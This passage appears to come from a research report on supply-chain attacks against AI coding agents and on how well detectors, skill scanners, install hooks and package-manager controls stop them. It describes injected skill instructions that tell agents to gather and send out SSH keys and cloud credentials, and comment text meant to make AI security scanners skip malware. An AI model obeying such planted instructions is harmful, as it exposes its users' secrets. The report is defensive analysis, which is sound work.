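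This skill is mainly a prompt injection because it includes an order to send the keys, but its false explanation is also a planted claim. It isn't clear whether any agent loaded the skill. Security researchers also upload their own test files to VirusTotal, and Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra caution that the rising number of risky skills submitted in 2026 doesn't mean all were harmful.

### Tampering with the agent's software

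On October 29, 2026, developers who used the editor Cursor could download a backdoored copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. An attacker had placed altered copies in Cursor's own extension marketplace under the extension's real name. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the copy it examined matched the normal extension except for 66 added lines, which ran before the legitimate code.

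According to Cursor's *Security notice*, those lines sent the attacker details about the computer and its user, including the username, the public IP address and the names of environment variables. They also added the attacker's SSH key and tried to open a lasting remote connection. Turning on the computer's remote login service requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most machines, so the attacker usually couldn't have logged in. Cursor still told affected users to replace their credentials, because removing the extension didn't remove everything it had installed.

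Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traced the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, which provided it with training and inference services. The key gave access to recorded coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, a few of which still contained credentials. The attacker used these credentials to get into some of the online services Cursor uses, and found another credential that let them put the altered extension on the servers that deliver marketplace downloads.

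No agent made a decision in the attack, so it isn't evidence that agents are gullible. The added code ran after the editor started, whether or not the model had read a file or proposed a command, so a model better at detecting attacks would have made no difference. The developers also had little reason for suspicion, since the extension had the right name and came from the usual place. Agents did contribute to the attack, though, because recordings of their sessions contained the credentials that let the attacker in.

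The incident also shows that early reports can be wrong or incomplete. On October 30, OpenSourceMalware wrote that the official extension had been compromised and that the malicious version was on Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace. A reader would naturally have suspected Anthropic's publishing account. Cursor later said that Open VSX never had the malware. Cursor is more credible on this point because it could inspect its own servers and had no obvious reason to blame them falsely. However, its first notice was also incomplete, since it listed one altered version and the November update listed two.

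Attackers can also change an agent's settings without altering its program. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* summarizes a Google finding about several break-ins at cryptocurrency organizations in North America and Europe. Google attributes them to UNC1069, the group it has linked to the axios attack. The group deceived people to gain access, then got into internal code repositories and changed Claude Code's configuration files so that the agent downloaded a backdoor.

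Whether the model was deceived depends on what the files contained. If they set up hooks, the harness ran the attackers' commands without any decision by the model. If they held written instructions, the agent followed a source it is supposed to trust. In both cases, the intruders already had access to private code. OpenAI saw little added risk in NVIDIA's AGENTS.md attack for much the same reason, but the cryptocurrency break-ins suggest that attackers find agents useful even after they have gained access.

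In another part of the hackerbot-claw campaign, the attacker broke into the release process of Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, and published a malicious editor extension. Pillar Security reports that the extension silently started Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro with the loosest permissions available and asked them to collect SSH keys and other secrets. An agent that complied would have been deceived about who was asking. But the extension could already run programs on the computer, so it probably could have searched for many of the same files without an agent.

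### People who installed harmful tools for their agents

Attackers can disguise malware as anything developers add to their agents, including interfaces, skills and settings. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* describes codexui-android, a package that worked as advertised and was under active development. For about a month, it also copied the user's Codex login tokens to an attacker's server every time it ran. One of these tokens doesn't expire, so the attacker could keep impersonating the user.

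Codex was only the target of the attack. The malicious code was only in the version on npm, so reading the public GitHub repository before installing, as a careful developer or agent might, wouldn't have exposed the theft. XZ Utils had a similar gap between its release and its repository.

Another file from Google's collection seems to have relied on deceiving job seekers. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found it in the Cursor settings folder of a project named as a coding challenge. When a developer opened the project in an editor, the file's instructions caused hidden code to download and run. The attack resembled campaigns that researchers often attribute to North Korea, in which attackers pose as employers and send programmers a technical test. A Mandiant analyst confirmed that the file was malicious, and scanners missed it for several days. The deception was aimed at the person who opened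 the project, not at the coding tool.

Two other files in the collection are harder to classify. They pointed Claude Code at unofficial servers instead of Anthropic's, which would let the operators of those servers read the user's prompts and code. One file also turned off error reports and cost warnings. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra treat the files as a threat and found few signs of a legitimate business behind one of the services. But they don't document any theft, and some users may have installed the settings deliberately to get cheaper access to the model.

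A malicious skill can deceive both the person who chooses it and the agent that follows it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports on a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs found on skills.sh, a public skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies did nothing harmful until they had built up a good number of installs. The attackers then added instructions telling agents to collect cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords and send them out.

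As in the event-stream attack, a developer who checked on the day of installation would have found nothing wrong. Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, nearly a third of which used Claude Code and OpenClaw to install malware. It found hundreds of empty names as well, which it believes attackers had reserved. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but copies already on developers' machines stayed until someone deleted them.

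Attackers on ClawHub, a registry of skills for OpenClaw, put their malware on websites that imitated OpenClaw's own instead of in the skill files. The skills only lured agents or people to those sites, so a scan of a skill file could not find the malware. An agent or person still had to download it, so a harness that limits network access could have helped at that step.

### What Google and Amazon report

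In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered how attackers misuse AI and target the tools built on it. Its coverage of coding tools is mainly about a criminal group that Google calls UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP. SiliconANGLE reports that the group compromised LiteLLM, a gateway to language models, in March 2026 and has since carried out large attacks on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub. The group also published altered copies of MCP servers, which are programs that connect agents to outside tools and data, and put malicious code in GitHub repositories that coding assistants download.

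The group's malware, Dustmaker, steals credentials. Coker (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, explains that the malware can take access tokens from the memory of GitHub's build machines. The group can use these tokens to publish compromised packages that pass automated trust checks. Dustmaker also adds or changes files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants use, where the changes are easy to overlook. The group sells stolen credentials for AI tools to other criminals.

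Some of those files were meant to influence agents. SecurityBrief US reports that the malware used configuration files to get AI assistants to run the attackers' scripts, and set up commands that run automatically when a project starts or builds. The group also put text in code comments to make AI-based security scanners fail or skip the malicious code beneath. Cloudflare had found the same kind of text in March. Google's observations are good evidence that criminals now write text aimed at AI models, but they don't include a success rate. The automatic commands would also run even if no model followed the attackers' instructions.

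Google also argues that coding assistants have sped up development and probably made people examine outside packages less closely. That fits Bagmar and Saraf's concern about losing the developer's glance at a command, but Google's claim is a judgment rather than a measurement.

Amazon's warning about coding tools is much less specific. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, published on July 29, 2026, says attackers are "beginning to probe AI-based code systems", but its main finding is about ordinary packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *AWS Blames North Korean Group for Axios and Other npm Supply Chain* reports that Amazon attributes the compromises of axios, debug, chalk and typo-crypto to one group, with medium confidence, because the attacks shared code and methods. The axios and chalk attacks began when attackers deceived human maintainers,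 so they aren't evidence about how agents judge text.

### Downloads, victims and retellings

The numbers attached to these incidents count different things, and few of them count victims.

| Incident | Reported figure | What it counts | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| react-codeshift | 237 repositories | Copies of one mistaken instruction | None |
| Cline | About 4,000 downloads | Downloads of the altered release | OpenClaw installed without consent |
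| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | At most 5,000 users | People who may have received an altered copy | Details of users' computers sent to the attacker; SSH keys added |
| codexui-android | 29,000 downloads a week | All downloads of the package | Login tokens stolen from people who ran it; number unknown |
| Cloned skills on skills.sh | More than 1.7 million installs | All installs of one family of skills | Instructions to steal credentials; number of victims unknown |

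The 1.7 million figure for skills.sh is a total of installs and doesn't estimate the number of victims, which could still be large. A person who installed several of the skills, or the same one on several machines, counts more than once. The total may also include installs from before the attackers added anything harmful, and someone who installed a skill and never used it again wouldn't have lost anything.

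Package download counts have similar problems, because mirrors, scanners and automated builds all add to them. Eriksen's baseline of 60 to 100 first-day downloads gives some idea of how many downloads are automated. That would be nearly all of react-codeshift's downloads but a tiny share for a package with 29,000 a week, where repeated installs by the same users probably inflate the count more.

Counts of malicious files are a poor measure of the number of victims. eSecurity Planet's *AI Attack Surfaces and Supply Chain Threats Define the Week* reports that the security company JFrog identified 969 malicious agent skills. Many of these could be near-identical copies, and a skill can only do harm if someone installs it.

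Most of the reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Eriksen works for Aikido, which sells software security tools, and Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend Google's AI-based scanner after showing what ordinary scanners missed. Their findings may still be correct. Eriksen gives the original commit and the daily download counts, which others can check, and security companies often see attacks that nobody else is looking for. But they have more reason to publish alarming cases than to report that attacks were rare. Cursor had reason to make its incident look small, so its upper limit of 5,000 users also deserves some caution.

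Headlines are an unreliable basis for counting attacks because they can present a demonstration as an attack or overstate what is known about the number of victims. eWeek called 0DIN's work a "Clean GitHub Repo Attack" in its headline, but the article describes a proof of concept, dated June 25, 2026. TechRadar wrote in its headline that the cloned skills were "hitting more victims than ever", but according to the article, Zenity couldn't tell how many people were affected.

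## Tests of detection signals

Attacks on coding agents usually leave signals a detector could check, such as a recently registered package or a registry the project has never used. The table lists the main ones.

| Kind | Signal | What it can reveal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Whether it exists | An invented or misspelled name that nobody has registered | Stops working once somebody registers the name |
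| Package | Age | A name that somebody registered recently, perhaps for an attack | Flags honest new packages; misses old packages that an attacker has taken over |
| Package | Downloads | A package that hardly anyone uses | Flags niche packages; mirrors and scanners inflate the counts; axios was hugely popular |
| Package | Maintainer history | A new owner, or an account with no record | A stolen account keeps its good record; registries may not publish the data |
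| Package | Closeness to a known name | Typos and lookalikes | Flags honest neighbors such as toml and tomli; misses invented names that resemble nothing |
| Package | Implausibly high version | A fake copy meant to outrank the real package | Some honest projects use dates as version numbers |
| Source | Unfamiliar registry | A package from a server the developer didn't choose | Many companies use their own registries; misses attacks that use PyPI or npm |
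| Source | Redirect inside a configuration file | A changed source that the install command doesn't show | Works only if the detector opens every file that affects the install |
| Text | Install instruction absent from the manifest | A package that somebody added to the README or an error message | Flags optional tools and neglected manifests |
| Text | Files that contradict each other | An edit to only one of them | Flags outdated documentation; misses consistent edits |
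| Text | Safety claim that nothing in the code supports | A false assurance | The supporting check may be in another file or system |
| Behavior | Install with no prior lookup | An agent relying on memory or on the project's text | Agents often skip lookups in harmless tasks; a lookup can also find the attacker's package |
| Behavior | Unexpected network traffic | Code that sends data out or downloads more code | Usually appears after the code has started; installs use the network anyway |

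Researchers have tested the package signals much more than the others. Bagmar and Saraf's agents handled contradictory files and planted error messages well. But many legitimate projects have outdated READMEs, and nobody seems to have measured how often the text signals would raise false alarms on them.

Installing a dependency without looking it up first is a weak warning sign. Sharma and colleagues found that agents often skip the lookup in harmless tasks. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 read a README that called a script a dependency installer, then ran the script without opening it. An alarm for this behavior would have been right in that test, but it would also go off during a lot of ordinary work.

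Tests of detectors usually report precision, the share of alerts that are correct, as well as recall. The false-positive rate, the share of good items that a detector flags, matters at least as much when attacks are rare.

### Detectors of invented package names

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu describe a detector that first checks whether a package exists on PyPI. If it does, a random forest (400 decision trees that vote) classifies the package using eight features of its name and two of its metadata. The two metadata features, the number of maintainers and whether there is a GitHub link, provide 82% of the classifier's signal.

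Raj and Sahu trained their classifier on package names from one language model's output and tested it on names from another's. In their first attempt, 73% of the rows in these tests contained names that were also in the training data. When they repeated the test with only unseen names, F1 ranged from 0.83 to 1.00. F1 combines precision and recall into a single score, so it doesn't show how many of the classifier's errors were false alarms.

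The corrected test is fairer, but the unseen names still came from the same collection as the training data. Each test set also contained only 2 to 12 invented names, so a single mistake could change the score a lot. A simple rule that flags any package with neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link did as well as the random forest, with an average F1 of 0.99 compared with 0.98. A name that isn't on PyPI has neither, so both methods may score well partly because they repeat the registry lookup.

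In a separate trial on 300 coding requests, the detector raised 179 flags, 90 of them for names that already existed on PyPI. Of those 90, 54 were for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` or `skimage`, which are the import names of real libraries. Raj and Sahu therefore seem largely mistaken in concluding that about half of the models' inventions already existed on PyPI as squatted names or low-quality lookalikes. Churilov found the same kind of error in counts of invented packages. Some of the flags may have been for install commands, where a warning would be useful, but the results don't separate those from imports.

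The classifier also tends to flag new legitimate packages, which Raj and Sahu expect to look suspicious for months after publication. They didn't test it on malicious packages with realistic metadata, so its performance against a careful attacker is unknown.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, June 2026) describes a detector that gives each warning a probability of being correct. The probability starts at 98% for a name that is missing from PyPI and 30% for a recently registered package with no listed author. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui chose these values by argument and judgment, and the detector adjusts them as people confirm or reject its warnings. The 30% counts as three correct warnings out of ten, so one false alarm would lower it to 3 in 11 (27%), and 20 false alarms would lower it to 3 in 30 (10%).

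The researchers tested the detector on 1,734 Python programs written by six models. The registry check alone had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 88.1%. Adding the metadata checks lowered precision to 91.5% and left recall unchanged.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the detector would find attacks. Hillah and colleagues labeled a name as invented if PyPI had no such package, which is also the detector's main rule. The metadata checks could only add false alarms under this definition, because any package they flag exists. They added ten flags, all for the same two packages, and the researchers didn't determine whether either was malicious. The ten flags also had a probability of only 30%, so the metadata checks would have changed nothing at the 50% cutoff that the researchers describe for calculating precision.

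The detector didn't learn from training data, so the closest thing to a test on unlike data is a comparison of two kinds of prompts. All 244 programs with invented packages were among the 600 written for prompts about obscure or made-up libraries, and none were among the 1,134 written for ordinary tasks. Recall was therefore measured only on prompts about such libraries, which often supplied the false name. The ordinary tasks probably produced no invented packages because they used mainstream libraries, since the models in Churilov's study did invent names when answering ordinary questions.

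### Scanners for agent skills

Skill scanners have to judge text and code together, and several public skill registries use them to warn users. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested four scanners that registries use and two from the wider community on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The table shows each scanner with the language model that gave it the best F1.

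| Scanner | Model | Precision | Recall | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter (community) | Qwen3.6 | 95.7% | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Qwen3.6 | 88.9% | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| skillscan-security (community) | None | 70.4% | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| ClawHub's own rules | None | 100% | 7.4% | 0% |

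Changing the model a scanner uses can affect results as much as changing the scanner. With GPT-5.4 instead of Qwen3.6, skill-vetter flagged 30.8% of the harmless skills, while its recall rose by less than two percentage points. On one collection of real skills, AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4. That collection was unusually hard because earlier researchers had labeled all 34 of its harmless skills as malicious.

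Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 of the findings behind the false alarms. More than a third concerned access to credentials or local files. In one case, a scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its API key to the service that had issued the key. Another 12% concerned a supposed mismatch between what a skill claimed and what it did. The mismatch was real in 43% of these, but it was often just an exaggerated description or unnecessarily broad permissions. An unsupported claim is therefore a reason to look more closely at a skill, but it is weak evidence of an attack.

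Across three models, skill-vetter missed malicious skills 177 times. In 151 of these cases, the model had detected the threat but then dismissed it. Yang and colleagues rewrote the scanner's prompt to address such errors, then tested it on skills they hadn't used for the rewrite, including skills from an additional dataset. Average F1 improved in eight of nine settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points.

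In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test on data unlike the training data. They combined skills from 11 sources and trained three simple classifiers on the wording of the skills' instructions. When they split the skills at random, the classifiers' macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for malicious and harmless skills) was 0.88 to 0.93. It fell to between 0.65 and 0.67 on three sources left out of the training data. The table compares the best classifier with three existing scanners on those three sources, with precision calculated from the reported counts and rates.

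| Detector | Precision | Recall | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained classifier | 70% | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| Cisco's scanner | 78% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | 44% | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

The trained classifier still caught nearly all the malicious skills, but apparently because it labeled most unfamiliar skills as malicious. Measuring only recall would not have revealed this. Most of the harmless skills in the test came from a single source, so the exact false-positive rate could be quite different for skills from other sources.

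Cisco's scanner caught 95.1% of malicious skills when Yang and colleagues ran it with a language model on the whole skill. It caught 2.5% when Wang and colleagues ran it without a model and only on the main instruction text. The two studies also tested different skills. In a third test, reported in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), the scanner flagged 73 of 80 malicious skills and 33 of 60 harmless ones. Adding a small language model lowered recall from 91% to 85% and raised the number of harmless skills flagged to 40. A buyer would need to know the exact configuration behind any advertised detection rate.

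Scanners also disagree about the same skills. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), at least one of three scanners flagged 35,600 of 67,453 skills. Of those, 82% were flagged by only one scanner and 1.3% by all three, partly because the scanners look for different things. SkillSpector mostly raised concerns about skills that the registry considered suspicious, whereas VirusTotal flagged most of the skills that the registry considered malicious. Requiring all three to agree would therefore miss most threats.

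*After the Party* (2026) compared three marketplace scanners with a reference set of judgments and found precision between 51% and 75% and recall between 22% and 61%. After weighting, about 24% of the cases that no scanner had flagged deserved a flag. A scanner that scores well on overtly malicious skills may still miss planted claims, since most of the scanners Liu and colleagues tried missed skills that merely recommended the wrong library.

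### Signed provenance

Some registries let a package carry provenance, a signed record of the source repository and automated build that produced it. A valid record shows that the package came from that build and that nobody has altered it since, but a malicious owner, or an attacker who had taken control of the build from the owner, could also produce a valid record.

An npm worm in August 2026 illustrates the difference. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that attackers published ten malicious versions of a code-generation tool, all with valid provenance. According to Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*, the malware ran during installation and collected cloud credentials. It then republished itself on npm, RubyGems and PyPI.

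The provenance was valid because the attackers published through the project's legitimate GitHub Actions (三村, 2026, *TanStack Query向けnpmにサプライチェーン攻撃 10個の悪性バージョン公開、認証情報を窃取する自己増殖型ワーム*). The signature therefore correctly identified where the package came from. An agent that treated it as proof of safety would have installed the worm with more confidence than it would an unsigned package.

Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance in September. The system that issues provenance records can also have flaws. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, described a flaw in trusted publishing, which lets an approved automated build publish to npm without a stored password or token.

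Provenance is a more useful signal when it is missing or has changed. The malicious code in codexui-android was only in the npm release, so the publisher would have struggled to produce an honest record linking that release to a build from the public repository. A project that normally signs its releases and suddenly publishes an unsigned one deserves a closer look. But many legitimate packages have never had provenance, so its absence alone is a poor reason to block an install.

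### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a company's agents install 100,000 packages, 10 of which are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious packages and flags 0.5% of the good ones. It raises 9 true alerts and about 500 false ones (0.5% of 99,990), so only about 1.8% of its alerts are true. It misses the other malicious package.

An alert is still informative, since a flagged package is about 177 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. But 98% of alerts are false alarms, so someone who investigates them may stop looking carefully. The next table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

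| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| The detector catches every malicious package | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
| 100 packages are malicious instead of 10 | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| The detector flags 0.05% of good packages | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| The detector flags 5% of good packages | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would barely change the share of alerts that are real, but cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value would raise that share more than eightfold. The number of malicious packages and the 90% catch rate are assumptions, because nobody has published either figure for coding agents.

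The 0.5% comes from Bagmar and Saraf, who ran the name and source parts of their pre-install check on the 1,000 most-downloaded PyPI packages. The check flagged five, each because its name was one character away from another popular package's, as with tomli and toml. This is a rate per package, but the example applies it to installs. If agents often install one of those five, the share of installs flagged could be much higher. A company could also remove those false alarms by exempting the five packages by name.

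Detection signals may wrongly flag obscure packages more often than popular ones. There are far more obscure packages, and many have names close to a popular package's, sometimes because they extend it. Popular packages are also nearly all well established, so testing on them provides little evidence of how well checks for age, downloads or maintainer history work. A company's private packages might not be on PyPI, in which case an existence check would flag them all.

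The test was also unlikely to reveal false alarms from the source check, because it used popular packages from PyPI. Bagmar and Saraf's list of trusted addresses covers only PyPI and its test site. A project that uses PyTorch's own registry, as many do, would trigger the check.

Skill scanners have the same base-rate problem, and their false-positive rates are higher. Yang and colleagues cite a survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. If skill-vetter scanned all of them at the rates it achieved with Qwen3.6, it would catch about 146 malicious skills and flag about 6,200 harmless ones, so 2.3% of its alerts would be correct. Its precision in the test was 95.7% because 60% of the test skills were malicious. The share of skills that are malicious could be even lower than the survey found, since Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 and considered only 95 clearly malicious.

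Combining signals can help if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a second check confirms 8 of the 9 true alerts in the package example and clears 95% of the 500 false ones. That would leave 33 alerts, 8 of them real. But many signals tend to fail together. A package published last week will usually have few downloads and a short maintainer history, so three warnings may reflect only one fact. Hillah and colleagues deal with this by using the highest probability from any one metadata rule, rather than combining the rules as if they were independent evidence.

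## Tests of defences

An alert protects a developer only if a person or program acts on it before the package's code runs. Defenders can intervene in the instructions the model receives, the commands and files it produces, the package manager, the environment where commands run, code review, and the registry. Researchers have tested instructions and automatic checks directly on coding agents. For most other defences, there is only evidence from past attacks or a recommendation.

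### Instructions to the model

The simplest defence is to add a security instruction to the prompt. Bagmar and Saraf added increasingly detailed security instructions to their setup request and gave it to three OpenAI models in Codex CLI. One project had an untrusted registry in its requirements file, and another listed a vulnerable version of urllib3, a networking library. Each percentage covers 15 runs.

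| Added instruction | Caught the registry | Caught the vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify package names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Flag any registry other than PyPI | 93% | 0% |

The rise from 0% to 93% probably overstates the effect a little. In the main experiment, the same three models caught the registry in 9 of 30 runs (30%) with no instruction. Compared with that rate, telling an agent to be careful did almost nothing, but telling it to check sources still made a large difference. The most detailed instruction also named the exact pip option the trap used, so it mostly tested whether the agent would follow a rule.

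None of these instructions mentioned versions. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every listed version for known vulnerabilities, it caught the urllib3 problem in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. It named the vulnerability, declined to install the package, and asked the user what to do. The test covered only one package and used a different company's model, so the result may not carry over to Codex. If the model was relying on memory, it would also miss vulnerabilities published after its training.

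Instructions therefore seem to help against the danger they describe and little else. The study doesn't report how often the instructions made agents reject legitimate projects, which matters because many companies have good reasons to use other registries. In *Beyond the Payload*, security rules increased warnings but didn't clearly reduce leaks.

Bagmar and Saraf also tested asking for a review after the install. Claude Sonnet 4.6 installed the malicious package from the local registry in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review of the new packages, Sonnet spotted the data collection and the untrusted source every time. Opus 4.8 refused the install in all ten of its runs, so there was no installed package to review.

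This is good evidence that Sonnet could recognize the threat, but the test was easy because the user asked whether anything looked "off" and the package's code openly collected information about the computer. The researchers recommend that harnesses run such a review by default. The review would come too late to stop the code from running, but it could prompt a developer to replace stolen passwords sooner. Nobody seems to have measured how many false alarms it would raise on clean installs.

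### Automatic checks on names, sources and versions

A pre-install check doesn't depend on the model thinking of the danger. Bagmar and Saraf wrote one for Claude Code as a hook of about 400 lines of Python. It works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a command, and the harness passes it to the hook before running it.
2. The hook lets the command through if it isn't a pip install.
3. Otherwise, the hook reads the package names, versions and registries in the command, and opens any requirements file that the command mentions.
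4. It flags registries other than PyPI and PyPI's test site, options that turn off a server's identity check, and changes to pip's configuration file.
5. It compares each package name with a set of popular ones. It flags a name that differs by one character, by two swapped letters, or only by a separator such as a hyphen.
6. It looks up each package on PyPI and flags any that are missing or first appeared less than 30 days ago.
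7. It looks up each exact version in OSV, a public vulnerability database, and flags a vulnerable one if a fixed release exists.
8. Any flag blocks the command. The agent receives the warnings and can correct the command or tell the user.

The hook covered 10 of the 11 scenarios the researchers assessed it on. It missed the planted error message because the recommended package was real, available on PyPI, and had an acceptable name. Only the context showed that the project didn't need the package, which the models detected in every run. The hook caught the vulnerable versions that every agent had installed, so it makes sense to use it alongside the models' own judgement.

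The researchers built the hook for these same scenarios, so its result of 10 out of 11 is weak evidence of how it would handle new attacks. One of the ten also looks doubtful. In the build-script project, the README told the agent to run a script that called pip itself, but the hook ignores commands that aren't pip installs. It could apparently catch this attack only if the agent ran pip directly. Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge that some other install commands get past the hook, and suggest that a production version should check the final set of packages instead of the command.

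The hook caught the dependency-confusion attack only because the company's registry wasn't on the trusted list. A company using the hook would have to add its own registry, and a fake public package from that registry would then pass the source check. None of the other checks looks for implausibly high version numbers.

Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a tool that looks up the latest release in the public registry when the agent is about to save a manifest or run a command that specifies a version. It blocks outdated versions, ranges that exclude the latest release, and packages that don't exist, then returns instructions for fixing the problem. The agent has to try again until the change passes YUL's check.

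With YUL installed, Claude Opus 5.5 first wrote an outdated version in 42 runs and ended on the latest release in 39 of them (93%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 52 of 54 such runs (96%). Two of the five failures involved a type of manifest entry that YUL couldn't read, and one was a deliberate choice of an older, compatible release.

The other two failures occurred because DeepSeek treated YUL as untrustworthy. It flagged a possible prompt injection in 11 runs, often because YUL recommended releases newer than DeepSeek's training data. Opus never did this. Claude Code tells the model that such messages come from a hook and should be treated as coming from the user, while OpenCode returned them as ordinary error messages. A harness therefore needs to identify its own safeguards clearly, or a model that is properly cautious about tool output may reject them.

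YUL is better at preventing neglect than at stopping attacks. It requires the latest release, which was malware on the morning of the axios attack. It also appears to let an agent install from a manifest that already contains an old version, because the agent isn't writing anything new. None of the 60 tasks contained planted text. In a separate trial, the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up, and YUL blocked it.

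*PackMonitor* acts even earlier, while the model is producing the package name. When the model begins a pip install command, PackMonitor blocks any continuation that can't lead to one of 706,618 names on a list from PyPI. In tests on five open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, it reduced the share of recommended packages that were invented from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero, but answers took 7% to 28% longer.

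The result of zero invented names follows from the design, because the researchers used PyPI's list both to restrict the models and to define an invented name. They didn't measure whether the models then chose the right package. A model that can't finish an invented name has to produce a real one, which could belong to an unrelated package or even a malicious lookalike.

The test covered only pip commands in chat answers, without agents or manifests. PackMonitor also needs access to the model's word probabilities, so it suits companies that run their own models better than people who use a hosted one. Such a company could replace PyPI's list with its own list of approved packages.

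### Package-manager controls

An approved-package list blocks every package the company hasn't vetted. Companies can enforce it with a proxy server between their developers and the public registries. This should work well against invented and misspelled names, which are blocked by default, as long as agents can't reach other registries. Staff have to spend time vetting new packages. Nobody seems to have tested such a list with coding agents.

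A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, including indirect dependencies. It usually also records a hash of each package, a short value computed from the package's contents that changes if anyone alters them. In strict mode, the package manager refuses to install anything that doesn't match the lockfile. A project whose lockfile predated the axios attack would have kept its older version of axios until someone updated the file.

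A lockfile also preserves mistakes. If the manifest contained a planted package or vulnerable version when someone created the lockfile, later installs will reproduce it. An agent with permission to regenerate the file can also remove the protection while fixing an unrelated error. Sharma and colleagues cite He, Vasilescu and Kästner, who argue that pinning versions within individual projects isn't enough to stop supply-chain attacks.

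According to Robert, a technical blogger, PyPI freezes releases after 14 days, so someone who takes over a maintainer's account can't add a malicious file to an older version that many projects already use.

#### Waiting periods

Package managers can also refuse releases that are too new, in the hope that someone will discover a malicious one before it is installed. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) found that more tools added this feature than any other over 16 weeks of updates. Dependabot has waited three days by default since August. Robert reports that pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, has waited 24 hours by default since April, while npm has offered the setting since February but leaves it off by default.

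There is no controlled test, but past attacks give a rough idea of how long a wait needs to be.

| Malicious release | Time before removal or discovery | Would a one-day wait have helped? | Would a seven-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| axios | About 3 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Cline | About 8 hours | Yes | Yes |
| torchtriton | About 5 days | No | Yes |
| codexui-android | About a month | No | No |
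| event-stream | About 7 weeks | No | No |

Even a short wait would have protected users from some of the fastest-spreading attacks. Bagmar and Saraf cite the 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, in which users downloaded malicious versions more than 119,000 times in under three hours. But the table assumes that the attacks would have been discovered just as quickly if everyone had waited. That is plausible when security companies scan new releases automatically, but less plausible when discovery depends on users, as it did with event-stream. An attacker can also publish a harmless package and add malicious code later, though a wait that applies to every release would still delay that update.

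The main drawback of delaying new releases is inconvenience. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a proxy that Jurković put between a company and the public registries to block releases less than seven days old. It refused 71 downloads in the first 12 days, and all those Jurković checked were normal releases of popular tools. Finding no attacks isn't surprising, since they are rare and the sample covers only one company for 12 days.

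Waiting can also delay a security fix. Nesbitt reports that Dependabot and Renovate, a similar program, can waive the waiting period when someone publishes a warning about the older version. npm's changelog lists a warning that appears when the waiting period blocks a fix, and a setting that exempts particular packages. YUL would conflict with a waiting period more directly, because it requires the release that the package manager blocks. To use both, a company would have to change YUL to accept the newest release that has passed the waiting period.

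#### Install scripts

npm 12 blocks dependencies' install scripts by default, and pnpm has done so since January 2025, according to Robert. Turning off scripts alone had left a gap. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that a dependency fetched from a Git repository could change which Git program npm used, and so run code even with scripts off. That is why npm 12 also blocks Git dependencies unless the user allows them.

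A malicious package can still run when the program imports it. Robert warns that the new defaults will break some projects whose packages need to compile code during installation. An agent that hits this failure might approve the install script, since npm provides a command to do that. The harness should probably let only a person run that command.

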